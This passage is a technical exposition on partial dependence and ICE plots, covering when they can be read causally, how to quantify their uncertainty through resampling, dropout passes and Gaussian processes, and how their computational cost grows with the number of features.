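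In a large trial that randomly assigns patients with identical records to a drug or therapy, half of each group might recover. The choice of treatment may make no difference to anyone, or half of the patients might recover only on the drug and the other half only on therapy. Both possibilities produce the same data and the same flat ICE curve.

Reading the curve as one person's counterfactual therefore requires the further assumption that the treatment effect is the same for everyone with the same recorded features. Trial data can sometimes refute this assumption, for instance if outcomes vary more under one treatment, but they cannot confirm it. The crossing lines in the depression trial are also averages over similar patients, even though treatment was assigned at random.

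A person's curve also has to be shifted up or down to pass through their actual outcome. Suppose a patient scored 17, and the model predicts 12 under the treatment they received and 9 under the other. The best guess for their score under the other treatment is then 14, the actual score minus the predicted improvement of 3.

### Letting the other features respond

Dropping mediators is not the only option. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, leave the fitted model as it is and change the rows on which they evaluate it. The user supplies a causal model, a set of equations for how the features influence one another, which doesn't have to include the outcome. The procedure for each background row and grid value is:

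1. Set the feature of interest to the grid value.
2. Recompute the downstream features from the equations, keeping the part of each value that the equations don't explain.
3. Run the fitted model on the new row.

Averaging over the rows gives a total dependence plot. It needs n × k model evaluations, the same as partial dependence.

In their example, school funding depends on parents' income, F = 2P³ + noise, and graduates' salaries depend on both, S = F − P² + noise. Take a row with P = 1 and F = 2.1, so its noise in funding is 0.1, and a model that has learned F − P² exactly. The prediction is 1.1. If P rises to 1.5, the ICE curve keeps F at 2.1 and gives 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15. The total dependence calculation raises F to 6.85 and gives 4.6. The ICE curve therefore shows the effect of richer parents if school funding stays the same, while total dependence shows the effect if funding rises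 with income. The ICE curve also relies on an unrealistic row, because funding at that income is normally close to 6.75.

Loftus and colleagues prove that an ICE curve shows the direct effect of a feature on the model's prediction, whatever the causal relations among the features. Partial dependence is the average of these direct effects. A feature's effect on the prediction can differ from its effect on the outcome. In the salary example, the true direct effect of parents' income is negative, but a random forest's partial dependence curve rises slightly.

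They also tried the method on real measurements of proteins in human cells, using a published causal graph. For a neural network that predicted the level of one protein, p44/42, the partial dependence, ALE and Shapley plots all sloped downwards as another protein, PKA, increased, but the total dependence curve rose. A researcher who wanted to know whether raising PKA would raise the prediction would get opposite answers from the total dependence curve and the other three plots.

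A causal reading of the curve is only as reliable as the causal graph behind it. Loftus and colleagues had to choose the direction of one arrow in the protein graph to avoid a cycle, and their simulations show that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading curve. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the right causal model can be hard to identify. If several models are plausible, the analyst can draw the curve for each and show the range.

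### A test in maize fields

Researchers have tested one set of model-based response curves in real fields. *Fertilizer recommendations for maize production in Ghana* uses a random forest trained on 3,136 yields from 482 experiments to draw the curves, which plot yield against fertilizer rate for particular sites. Each is in effect an ICE curve, with the site's soil and climate held fixed. Confounding should be less of a problem than in ordinary farm records, because experimenters rather than farmers chose the rates.

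The researchers then compared the model's recommended rates with those of three established methods. KNUST, a Ghanaian university, reports in *ML improves fertilizer efficiency and maize yields* that the model's rates gave the highest yield at six of 14 sites, generally with less phosphorus and potassium than conventional methods recommend. The differences in yield were not always statistically significant. If all four methods were equally good, the model's would come first at six or more sites about 11% of the time by chance.

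This is modest evidence that the curves led to sensible recommendations, but it doesn't confirm the shape of any curve. Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues (2024), in *Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?*, warn that a model can predict yields accurately and still recommend very inaccurate fertilizer rates. Predicting yield mostly requires knowing which fields are good, whereas a recommendation depends on the slope of the fertilizer curve.

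### Using the curves only to describe a model

Padmanabhan and colleagues advise clinical researchers not to rely on partial dependence plots for causal answers, because the plots show association. The best argument for this advice is that the assumptions behind a causal reading are hard to check. The data alone can't show that no confounder is missing, and people who collect data for prediction rarely think about back-door paths.

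The rule is too strong mathematically, because the curve does equal the causal effect when the premises hold. It is still close to the practical advice of Zhao and Hastie, who say that the plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

A description of the model is enough to find its mistakes, as when a model rated asthma patients as low-risk. It is also enough for forecasting when nobody intends to change anything. A grain buyer predicting the harvest can use the maize model without soil, because 4.6 and 2.4 tonnes are the right averages as long as farmers keep fertilizing as they do now. A farmer deciding whether to buy fertilizer needs to know how much the fertilizer itself adds, which is 1 tonne.

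Some questions about the model itself are also causal. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) shows that the assumption of no hidden confounders holds automatically for a model's own output, because only the inputs determine it. The inputs can still affect one another. Suppose a loan applicant asks whether a higher salary would improve their predicted credit risk. The ICE curve for salary holds their savings fixed, but someone who earns more may also save more. Answering the applicant's question requires a causal model of how salary affects savings, but not of what affects repayment.

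## Uncertainty about the curves and the sampling it adds

So far, each curve has come from one fitted model and one set of background rows. Different rows, or a second training run, would have produced a somewhat different curve. Some models also give an estimate of how unsure they are. Published plots often show a single shaded band around the curve, which can stand for any of three quantities:

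| | What varies | Size at one grid value | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | the background rows | standard deviation of the n predictions, divided by √n | none |
| Learner variance | the training data and the random seed | spread of the curves from M retrained models | M training runs, each followed by predictions on the whole grid |
| Predictive uncertainty | the weights within one trained model | spread over T stochastic forward passes or T posterior samples | T predictions for every row at every grid value |

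A posterior sample is one version of the model that is plausible given the data, drawn at random by a Bayesian method.

### Error from the background rows

A partial dependence curve is the average of n ICE curves, so its standard error at each grid value is about SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the ICE curves' heights there. The procedure has already computed those heights, so estimating the error needs no new model evaluations.

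In the example with f = 3·area − 0.5·age and four houses, the predictions at 100 square metres were 295, 290, 285 and 280 thousand dollars. Their standard deviation is about 6.5, so their average of 287.5 has a standard error of about 6.5/√4 = 3.2. The error is the same at every area because the model is additive and its ICE curves are parallel. Four other houses could move the line up or down, but its slope would still be 3. Shifting the curve so that it averages zero removes this error.

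Interactions also make the shape of the partial dependence curve uncertain. In the model that multiplies area by the district's price per square metre, the four houses had slopes of 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,000 dollars per square metre. Their average, 3,000, has a standard error of about 460, which shifting the curves vertically does not remove.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, turn this error into a 95% band by multiplying it by a value from the t-distribution, about 2 for large samples and 3.2 for four rows. The 95% applies to each grid value separately, so the chance that the curve leaves the band somewhere is higher than 5%. The band also applies only to the one fitted model.

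### Retraining the model

Molnar and colleagues describe a researcher who trains a random forest on 918 patients to predict heart disease. The predicted risk rises with age and has a small bump around 55. With more background rows, the researcher could estimate this forest's bump more precisely but wouldn't learn whether it holds for patients in general, because a forest trained on other patients might not have it.

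To answer such questions, one has to define what the curve should estimate. Molnar and colleagues apply the partial dependence formula to the true average outcome for each combination of features, E[Y | X], instead of to the model. The resulting curve is a property of the process that produced the data, so it is unknown for real data, but in a simulation one can compute it and compare a model's curve with it. Molnar and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm is right on average at every input, over all the training sets it might have received, then its partial dependence is also right on average. The proof swaps the order of averaging over training sets and over rows. The condition is demanding. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship violates it, and a flexible algorithm with too few data can violate it too.

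A single training run can still be far from that average. To measure how far, Molnar and colleagues train the model M times on different random parts of the data, draw each model's curve from the rows it did not train on, and average the M curves. If V is the variance of the M heights at a grid value, the variance of the averaged curve is

(1/M + c) × V,

where c is the number of rows used for each curve divided by the number used for training. With fresh data for every model, c would be zero and this would be the usual formula for an average. But the M models normally come from one data set and share many rows, so they resemble one another more than independent models would. The term c is a rough correction for this. With 15 models, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, c is 0.58. The factor in front of V rises from 0.07 to 0.65, and the band becomes about three times as wide.

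Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on two simulated functions, using linear models, decision trees and random forests and repeating each experiment 10,000 times. A 95% band should contain its target 95% of the time, and it did when every model had fresh data. With one data set, the bands contained the target 33% to 59% of the time without the correction and 80% to 98% with it. Using more models made the bands narrower but less reliable, because the data contain limited information. They recommend about 15 models.

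The target in that test was the average curve over retrained models, so a band can pass it and still miss the true curve if the learning algorithm is biased. Retraining with new random seeds on the same data would give an even narrower band, since it leaves out the variation between training sets.

Each of the 15 models has to be trained separately. Each model's curve uses 36.8% of the rows, so the 15 curves together need about 5.5 times as many model evaluations as one curve that uses all the rows.

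The choice of algorithm also affects the curve. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the partial dependence curves of a Rashomon set, all the models from an automated search that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It computes a band around this average by resampling the models in the set and recomputing the average. The band measures how stable the average is, so it narrows as the set grows, even if half of the curves rise and half fall. Plotting the individual curves would show this disagreement.

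### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of a curve into four parts. The error is the difference between the model's estimated curve and the true function's partial dependence, and its expected square at each grid value is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

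Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets. Model variance, or learner variance, is the variation between models trained on different data. Estimation variance is the squared Monte Carlo error, the variance of the ICE curves divided by n. Estimation bias is systematic error from the choice of rows, and for partial dependence it is zero if the model was not trained on those rows.

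They also prove that, once the curves average zero, a feature without interactions in the model has no estimation variance, as in the four-house example.

ALE curves have the same four parts, but their estimation variance grows faster in small samples. Each interval contributes the variance of its prediction differences divided by the number of rows in that interval, and these contributions add up along the curve. Empty or wide intervals add estimation bias.

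Heiß and colleagues measured the four parts on data from three known functions. The first had two interacting features with a correlation of 0.9, the second was the standard test function with the sine term, and the third was a physics formula for the interference of waves. They used data sets of 1,250 or 10,000 rows and fitted two kinds of model, boosted trees and a sum of smooth curves and pairwise interactions, each in a well-tuned and a deliberately overfitted version. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data. To isolate the estimation variance, they also kept boosted models fixed and drew 30 new sets of rows for each.

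They computed each curve in three ways: from the rows that trained the model, from a held-out fifth of the data after training on the rest, and by five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, draws each one's curve from the fifth of the data it did not see, and averages the five curves. For a feature inside the sine term, with 1,250 rows and boosted trees, the variances of the partial dependence curve were:

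| Rows used for the curve | Overfitted trees: model variance | Overfitted trees: estimation variance | Tuned trees: model variance | Tuned trees: estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 training rows | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| 250 held-out rows | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The held-out curves use a fifth as many rows and have about five times the estimation variance, as the formula predicts. But the model variance is much larger than the estimation variance in every row of the table. For the curves from the training rows, a band based only on SD/√n would be about a fifth of the right width, and more background rows would barely improve the curve.

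Bias can be larger than both variances, and retraining doesn't reveal it. For tuned boosted trees and the function with correlated features, the average squared error of a held-out curve from 1,250 rows was 0.30, of which variance made up only 0.012. With 10,000 rows, the error was still 0.18 and the variance had fallen to 0.004. Retraining these trees 15 times would give similar curves with the same bias. Extrapolation is a likely cause of the bias, given the correlation of 0.9. The tuned smooth model, whose form suits the function, had an error of 0.009 with 1,250 rows.

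### Training rows or held-out rows

Some practitioners use the training rows because there are more of them, while others avoid them because an overfitted model may have memorized them. In theory, held-out rows are better, since only they guarantee zero estimation bias.

In the simulations, the bias from using training rows was too small to matter for partial dependence, even with overfitted models. This is plausible because most grid values differ from the feature's original value in the training row, so the model can't simply return a memorized prediction. The number of rows mattered more. Training rows or cross-validation usually gave the smallest error, and the difference was larger for ALE. For the correlated feature above and tuned trees, the squared error of the ALE curve was 0.016 with the training rows, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 with the held-out fifth.

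Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training rows is safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is the better choice when the model may be overfitted. In the table, cross-validation halves the model variance of the overfitted trees, since averaging five models cancels some of their errors. The cross-validated curve describes the average of the five, so checking the one model that a bank or hospital will use requires that model's own curve. The evidence comes from functions with few features and from two kinds of model, and the study did not test cases where the rows for the curve come from a different population than the training rows.

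### Missing values

Real data sets often have gaps, and many analysts fill them in before training. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) tested how this affects the bands. They simulated 1,000 rows with correlated features, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values and filled the gaps in several ways. Single imputation fills each gap once, for example with the feature's mean or a random forest's prediction. Multiple imputation fills the gaps at random several times, producing several complete data sets. They retrained models on resampled rows, applied the corrected formula of Molnar and colleagues and repeated everything 1,000 times.

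The partial dependence curves had little bias with any method, but single imputation underestimated their variance, so the 95% bands missed the true values too often. Multiple imputation gave coverage close to 95% in most cases. With single imputation, every retrained model is fitted to the filled-in value as if it had been measured, so the variation between the models doesn't include the uncertainty about that value. Multiple imputation includes it through the differences between the filled-in data sets. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, the results were often worse, and with linear models none of the methods did well for partial dependence.

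This takes considerable computation. Golchian and Wright used 40 filled-in data sets when 40% of the values were missing, and retraining 15 models on each means fitting 600 models.

### Colouring a curve by the model's uncertainty

Retraining large neural networks takes a lot of computation. An alternative measure of uncertainty is the variance over T stochastic forward passes through a single network. The randomness often comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units and can stay on during prediction.

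Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations*, add this information to partial dependence and ICE plots. They use at least 50 passes, and the procedure for partial dependence is:

1. Compute the variance over T passes for every training row. The 25th and 75th percentiles of these variances separate low, medium and high uncertainty, and experts in the field can adjust the limits.
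2. Set the feature of interest to one of its observed values in all rows and average the predictions, as usual.
3. Run T passes for each of the changed rows, compute each row's variance and assign the row to one of the three groups.
4. Colour the point on the curve by the most common group. A ring chart shows the share of rows in each group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other observed values.

The ICE version follows a single row and colours each point of its curve by that row's variance. Both versions multiply the number of model evaluations by roughly T, and Mehdiyev and colleagues warn that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation for inputs with many dimensions.

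They built the plots into a dashboard for a manufacturer that needs to predict how long each production step will take. In their example, the network predicts 155 minutes for a cutting step, with a standard deviation of 33 minutes and high uncertainty. The ICE plot shows that if another available worker did the job, the prediction would drop to about 103 minutes with medium uncertainty. Across all rows, a larger share of predictions also have low uncertainty with this worker than with the assigned one (33.1% against 21.2%), and the planner in the example makes the swap.

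The uncertainty groups are relative, so a quarter of the training rows always count as low uncertainty, even if the network's predictions are uncertain for all of them. The swap also relies on a causal reading of the curve, which would be wrong if the difficulty of the order is a missing confounder.

Mehdiyev and colleagues evaluated the dashboard in a one-hour interview with two process experts, a factory manager and a production manager. Both could read the plots after a short introduction and quickly got used to the colours. They found a density plot of the passes the easiest way to see the uncertainty, and they asked for a way to limit the plots to similar cases. The interview is good evidence that people who know the factory can understand the display. It did not test whether the experts would plan better with the colours than with an ordinary plot, or whether predictions marked as uncertain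 have larger errors. Checking the errors would require comparing the predictions with the actual durations, and Mehdiyev and colleagues leave measures of this kind to future work.

### The uncertainty of an average

The colours in the partial dependence plot show the uncertainty of the network's predictions for individual rows, not the uncertainty of their average, which is the height of the curve. A Gaussian process is well suited to working out the uncertainty of the average because it gives a mean and a variance for every prediction and a covariance for every pair of predictions. The covariance measures how much the errors in two predictions tend to go in the same direction.

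Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) derive a band from these numbers in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*. Fix a grid value, and let F₁, …, F_n be the uncertain predictions for the n background rows at that value. The partial dependence is

(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_n)/n.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. If K is the n × n table with the covariance of F_i and F_j in row i and column j, and the variances on its diagonal, dividing the sum by n gives

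s² = (1/n²) × (sum of all n² entries of K) = (1/n²)·1ᵀK1,

where 1 is a column of n ones, so that 1ᵀK1 is a compact way of writing the sum.

Take n = 100 rows whose predictions each have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, only the 100 diagonal entries are different from zero, and s² = 100/10,000 = 0.01. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all 10,000 entries are 1 and s² = 1. In between, if every pair has correlation ρ,

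s² = 0.01 + 0.99·ρ.

| Correlation between the rows' errors | s² | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every case in the table has the same 100 variances, yet the band can be ten times as wide in one as in another. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes it more than three times as wide as under independence. Errors are usually correlated, since all the rows share one model and the same value of the feature of interest. A model trained on few houses of 200 square metres will probably err in the same direction on most of them.

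Moosbauer and colleagues also use a simpler estimate, the average of the n variances, which is 1 in every row of the table. It is conservative because it can never be smaller than s². It also doesn't need the covariances, which for 1,000 background rows would mean a million numbers at each grid value. They argue that it is less sensitive to a wrong choice of kernel, the formula that determines the covariances, but the evidence is unclear because the paper contradicts itself about which of the two estimates gave more stable results.

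Moosbauer and colleagues developed the bands for automated searches for good training settings, such as a network's learning rate or number of units. These searches try promising settings often and others rarely, so the Gaussian process is much more certain in some regions than in others. In one search, the curve for the maximum number of units rose although the true curve fell. The band was wide enough to show that the curve was uncertain, but it didn't show where the curve could be trusted. They therefore divide the rows into regions with similar uncertainty, much as REPID does with the shapes of curves. On 35 data sets, six splits made the average band in the region around the best settings 31% to 52% narrower, depending on the setting plotted.

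Bands of this kind leave out the Monte Carlo error because they treat the background rows as fixed. Molnar and colleagues tested them on a linear function of five features with 200 rows of data. The 95% bands contained the true curve 66% of the time for a Gaussian process and 34% for a linear model of the right form. Corrected bands from 15 retrained models contained it 95% of the time. For the linear model, however, the missing error affects only the height of the curve, since its ICE curves are parallel. Shifting every curve to average zero would remove it. With interactions, the total variance is the sum of the two variances, s² + SD²/n.

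### The spread of the ICE curves

A band drawn from the ICE curves, such as their average plus or minus one standard deviation, shows how much the curves differ between rows, not the uncertainty in the model's predictions. Moosbauer and colleagues note that the R package *pdp* can draw this band.

Their example is a model that predicts the same number for every input but has a variance of 100 at each one. All its ICE curves coincide, so the spread is zero, although every prediction could easily be wrong by 10. The opposite case is a formula whose coefficients are known exactly, such as a shipping company's price list. Its ICE curves can lie far apart because parcels differ in weight and distance, but none of them is uncertain.

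Collecting more rows shrinks the Monte Carlo error SD/√n towards zero, while the spread of the ICE curves settles at a fixed value. The model's own uncertainty s generally stays above zero because the rows' errors are correlated.

### One draw for all rows

A neural network with dropout has no table K to add up, but the analyst can use T random passes instead. Each pass switches off a random set of units. For a band around the average, the same units have to be off for all background rows within a pass.

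Suppose a network predicts a price of either 2 or 4 thousand dollars per square metre, depending on whether dropout switches off one particular unit, which happens half the time. At 100 square metres, the prediction is either 200 or 400 thousand dollars. If all 100 background houses share the same dropout draw in each pass, their average is 200 in half the passes and 400 in the others, with a standard deviation of 100. This is the correct spread, because the uncertainty is about which slope holds for all the houses. If each house gets a separate draw, about half the houses get 200 and half get 400 in every pass, so the average stays close to 300. Its standard deviation is 100/√100 = 10, which makes the band ten times too narrow.

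Using a separate dropout draw for each row sets all the covariances between rows to zero. This is easy to do by accident, since dropout software normally makes a new draw for each row it receives. The variance for a single row is the same whether or not rows share draws, so the procedure of Mehdiyev and colleagues doesn't depend on sharing them.

Each pass should also use the same draw at every grid value. In the example, each pass then gives a straight line with slope 2 or 4, and the T lines show uncertainty about the slope but not about the straightness. With a new draw at each grid value, each pass would give a jagged line that jumps between the two lines. Sharing the draw also lets the analyst shift each of the T curves to average zero before computing the band, so that the band shows only the uncertainty about the curve's shape.

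The same rule applies to posterior samples. Each sample is a complete model, so the analyst computes a whole partial dependence curve from each one. Using the same sample across a curve doesn't change the number of model evaluations.

### How many passes are enough

The band's width is itself an estimate from T numbers. If the outputs are normally distributed, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by a fraction of about

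1/√(2(T − 1))

of its true value. For T = 50 this is 1/√98, or about 10%. The average of the passes has an error too, which is 1/√T of the standard deviation:

| Passes T | Error in the estimated standard deviation | Error in the average, as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 32% |
| 50 | 10% | 14% |
| 200 | 5% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 1.4% |

A standard deviation of 33 minutes estimated from 50 passes could therefore easily have been 30 or 36. That is precise enough for most readers of a plot, but the error matters more when a threshold turns the number into a colour. The variance is off by about 20%, so a row near the limit between medium and high may change colour the next time someone runs the program. This affects a single ICE curve more than a partial dependence plot, where the colour depends on many rows.

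Outputs that are far from normal need more passes. With 50 passes, the error in the estimated standard deviation is about 16% for the double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In the cutting example, the 95% interval ran from 70.7 to 199.6 minutes around a prediction of 154.9, so it extended 84 minutes below the prediction and 45 above. An interval of two standard deviations on either side would have run from about 89 to 221 minutes. Percentiles allow for this asymmetry, but with 50 passes the ends of a 95% interval depend on the one or two most extreme values on each side.

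When all background rows share the same draws, adding rows doesn't make up for a small T, because 50 passes produce 50 average curves whether each curve averages 100 rows or 10,000. A later section discusses how best to divide a fixed number of evaluations between rows and passes.

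## How the number of evaluations grows with input dimension

A single partial dependence plot takes k × n model evaluations, one for each combination of grid point and background row, regardless of the number of features, d. With k = 20 grid points and n = 1,000 rows, the plot for one feature takes 20,000 evaluations whether the model has ten inputs or ten thousand. When Mehdiyev and colleagues call the amount of computation prohibitive for inputs with many dimensions, they must therefore mean the computation for a whole set of plots, for which they give no figures.

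### What one plot costs

The same k × n predictions are also enough to draw the ICE plot and to calculate anything derived from it, such as the centred curves and the Monte Carlo error.

The choice of grid, however, can greatly increase the number of evaluations. The algorithm that Goldstein and colleagues published uses the feature's n observed values as the grid and evaluates the model at each of them for every row, which takes n² evaluations. For their 5,000 white wines, that is 25 million evaluations for pH alone, compared with 100,000 for a grid of 20 points. Mehdiyev and colleagues use every distinct value in the training data, and they suggest grouping the values into bins to reduce computation. Binning loses little detail in the plot, because few screens are wide enough to show 5,000 separate points on a curve.

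A plot of two features takes k² × n evaluations, or 400,000 in the example, and a joint function of three features takes 8 million. Each additional feature multiplies the number of evaluations by 20.

### The accuracy of the average

The error of an average over background rows stays at SD/√n however many complement features there are, because each row supplies a value for all of them at once. An average over 783 complement features therefore doesn't need far more rows than an average over nine. It would if the analyst used a grid for the complement features too. With five values per feature, nine features make almost two million combinations, and for 783 features the number of combinations has 548 digits.

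Goldstein and colleagues point out that the rows become more thinly spread as the number of features grows, so more of the predictions are extrapolations. Adding background rows doesn't correct those. More features also mean more curves that can be inaccurate. If 784 curves each have a correct 95% band, about 39 of them will still lie outside their bands at any given grid value. Someone who picks the most striking of the 784 is quite likely to pick a curve with a large error.

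### All features and all pairs

The cost depends on d once the analyst wants a plot for every feature, or for every pair of features:

| Task | Number of plots | Model evaluations | If d doubles, the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | k·n | stays the same |
| Every feature | d | d·k·n | doubles |
| Every pair of features | d(d−1)/2 | d(d−1)/2 · k²·n | roughly quadruples |

If the analyst estimates uncertainty by running T stochastic forward passes for every changed row, every count in the table grows by a factor of T. The next table uses k = 20, n = 1,000 and T = 50, and assumes a computer that makes 10,000 predictions a second. The first input is an ordinary data set with ten features. The second is a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels. The third is a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 features because each pixel has a red, a green and a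 blue value.

| Input | Every feature | Every feature, 50 passes | Every pair | Every pair, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 200,000 (20 seconds) | 10 million (17 minutes) | 18 million (30 minutes) | 900 million (25 hours) |
| 784 features | 15.7 million (26 minutes) | 784 million (22 hours) | 123 billion (142 days) | 6.1 trillion (19 years) |
| 150,528 features | 3.0 billion (3.5 days) | 151 billion (174 days) | 4.5 quadrillion (14,000 years) | 227 quadrillion (718,000 years) |

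Plotting every feature of the colour image takes half a week without the 50 sampling passes and half a year with them, so the passes make it impractical. Plotting the pairs of pixels in the digit would take 142 days even without sampling, so it is impractical either way.

Most tabular data sets are closer to the first row, though they often have more background rows. In the time-use study, plots for a hundred activities would take about 60 million evaluations, or 1.7 hours at the same speed.

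### Passes and retrained models

The procedure of Mehdiyev and colleagues takes slightly more than T × k × n evaluations, because it also needs k × n ordinary predictions for the curve and T passes for every training row to set the uncertainty limits. With the numbers above, the first plot takes 1,000,000 + 20,000 + 50,000 = 1.07 million evaluations. Later plots can reuse the limits.

Fifty passes is a moderate choice. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), a study of networks that generate images of scientific data, found that the estimated uncertainty levelled off at around 100 passes. Using 100 would double all the sampled figures in the table.

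An ICE curve for a single row needs far fewer evaluations than a partial dependence curve because there are no background rows to average over. With sampling, it takes k × T = 1,000 evaluations. The curves for all 784 pixels of one digit take 784,000 evaluations, or 78 seconds, and those for one colour image take about four hours. The warning about prohibitive computation therefore applies mainly to partial dependence. A planner studying one factory order can get every feature's curve, with its uncertainty, almost immediately.

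Using M retrained models also multiplies the number of evaluations by M, and the training takes further computation. Fifteen retrained models would need 235 million evaluations for the digit if each used all 1,000 rows, which would take 6.5 hours. The two factors multiply, so 15 networks with 50 passes each need 750 times as many evaluations as one network without sampling. For the digit, that is nearly 12 billion evaluations, which would take two weeks.

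### Slower predictions on larger inputs

The table assumes the same speed in every row, so it tends to understate the time for larger inputs. A prediction usually takes more work when there are more inputs. The small neural network described at the beginning, with two hidden layers of 100 units, does one multiplication per weight for each prediction. It has 11,100 weights with ten inputs, 88,500 with 784 inputs and about 15 million with 150,528 inputs.

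For this kind of network, making all the single-feature plots takes about 15,000 times as many predictions for the colour image as for ten features, and each prediction takes about 1,400 times as many multiplications, so the total work is about 20 million times as large. Once the first layer accounts for most of the multiplications, the work for all single-feature plots grows with the square of d, while the number of evaluations grows in proportion to d. Networks designed for images have far fewer weights because they reuse them across the picture, but their work still grows with the number of pixels.

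Decision trees are an exception. A tree of depth six asks at most six questions about a row, however many features the row has.

### Every subset of features

Three or more features can interact jointly, so partial dependence on pairs doesn't capture every interaction. A complete description of a model needs the partial dependence on every subset of its features. There are 2ᵈ subsets of d features, counting the empty one, which is 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty.

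Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, require the same sums. Take one row, and let v(S) be the partial dependence on the features in a subset S, evaluated at that row's own values. For the empty subset, v is the average prediction. Adding feature j to S changes the value by v(S and j) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of these changes:

φ_j = (1/d) × Σ [v(S and j) − v(S)] / C(d−1, s),

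where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain j, s is the number of features in S, and C(d−1, s) is the number of such subsets of that size. (Some versions use conditional averages for v instead.)

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give an example with two features. The average prediction is 5. The partial dependence is 10 at the row's value of feature 1, 3 at its value of feature 2, and 12 with both features set. Each feature can come first or second:

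| | Change if added first | Change if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 7 |
| Feature 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 |

The two Shapley values add up to 7, the difference between this row's prediction of 12 and the average of 5. Feature 2 gets zero although it changes the prediction in both cases, because the two changes cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the separate effects and the interactions. In this example, the separate effects are 5 for feature 1 and −2 for feature 2, and the interaction is 4. Each Shapley value is the feature's own effect plus half of the interaction.

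The example needs four values of v, and d features need 2^d. Each value is an average over n background rows, so explaining one row takes about 2^d × n evaluations. At 10,000 evaluations a second and with 1,000 background rows, this takes 1.7 minutes for ten features, 29 hours for twenty and 3.4 years for thirty. Explaining 1,000 rows takes 1,000 times as long. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the number of subsets is 237 digits long. Liu and colleagues call the direct method intractable in many applications. Programs that compute Shapley values usually sample some of the subsets or use the structure of the model.

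### Comparing the formulas with measured times

Wettenstein and colleagues timed scikit-learn's brute-force method, which makes all k × n evaluations for each feature. Their data set with the most features, used for fraud detection, had 472,432 rows and 397 features, and the model was a boosted ensemble of 100 trees. With k = 5, plotting every feature takes 938 million evaluations. The run took 58.5 minutes, or about 267,000 evaluations a second, so the 10,000 a second assumed above is slow for a tree model on this scale. With k = 10, the run took 112.4 minutes, which is 1.92 times as long, compared with the factor of 2 given by the formula.

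The formulas also give the ratio between the cost of all pairs and the cost of all single features:

[d(d−1)/2 · k²·n] / [d·k·n] = (d−1)·k/2.

For the fraud data this ratio is 396 × 5/2 = 990, so the two-way plots should take 990 times as long as the 58.5 minutes for the single-feature plots, or about 40 days. Wettenstein and colleagues give a time of about 35 days, which is 855 times as long.

That estimate is only a partial check, because they measured the time per pair but took the number of pairs from the formula. They timed ten pairs, which took 382 seconds, and multiplied the average of 38.2 seconds by the 78,606 pairs in the data. A single feature took 8.8 seconds on average, so a pair took 4.3 times as long, compared with the factor of k = 5 that the formula gives.

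Their timings for three small data sets are a better test because they ran every pair:

| Data | Rows | Features | Every feature, k = 5 | Every pair, k = 5 | Ratio by the formula | Ratio of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 353 | 10 | 0.25 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 22.5 | 14 |
| Breast cancer | 455 | 30 | 0.67 seconds | 46 seconds | 72.5 | 69 |
| California housing | 16,512 | 8 | 2.3 seconds | 37 seconds | 17.5 | 16 |
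| Network intrusion | 4,898,431 | 127 | 72 minutes | 9.5 days (estimate) | 315 | 190 |
| Fraud | 472,432 | 397 | 58.5 minutes | 35 days (estimate) | 990 | 855 |

The breast cancer and housing data agree with the formula to within about 10%. The diabetes run was so short that start-up time probably accounts for much of the difference. The intrusion data most likely differ because many of their columns contain only yes or no. Such a column needs only two grid points whatever k is, and a pair of them needs four instead of 25. In all five cases the formula overestimates how much longer the pairs take, but by less than a factor of two.

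### Counting the H-statistic

The H-statistic, which measures the strength of an interaction, costs more than the plots because it uses the rows themselves as the grid. It evaluates each partial dependence function at the n observed values, and each of those evaluations averages over n background rows. For a pair of features, it needs the joint function and the two separate ones, which makes 3n² evaluations. To test one feature against all the others together, it needs the partial dependence on that feature, the partial dependence on all the others, and the n original predictions, or 2n² + n in total. (*Feature Interaction* gives 2n² for the pair and 3n² for the single feature, which looks like an accidental swap.)

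With 1,000 rows, one pair of features takes 3 million evaluations, while its two-way plot and both one-way plots together take 440,000. All 45 pairs of ten features take 55 million if the analyst reuses the ten one-way functions. At 10,000 evaluations a second, that takes about an hour and a half.

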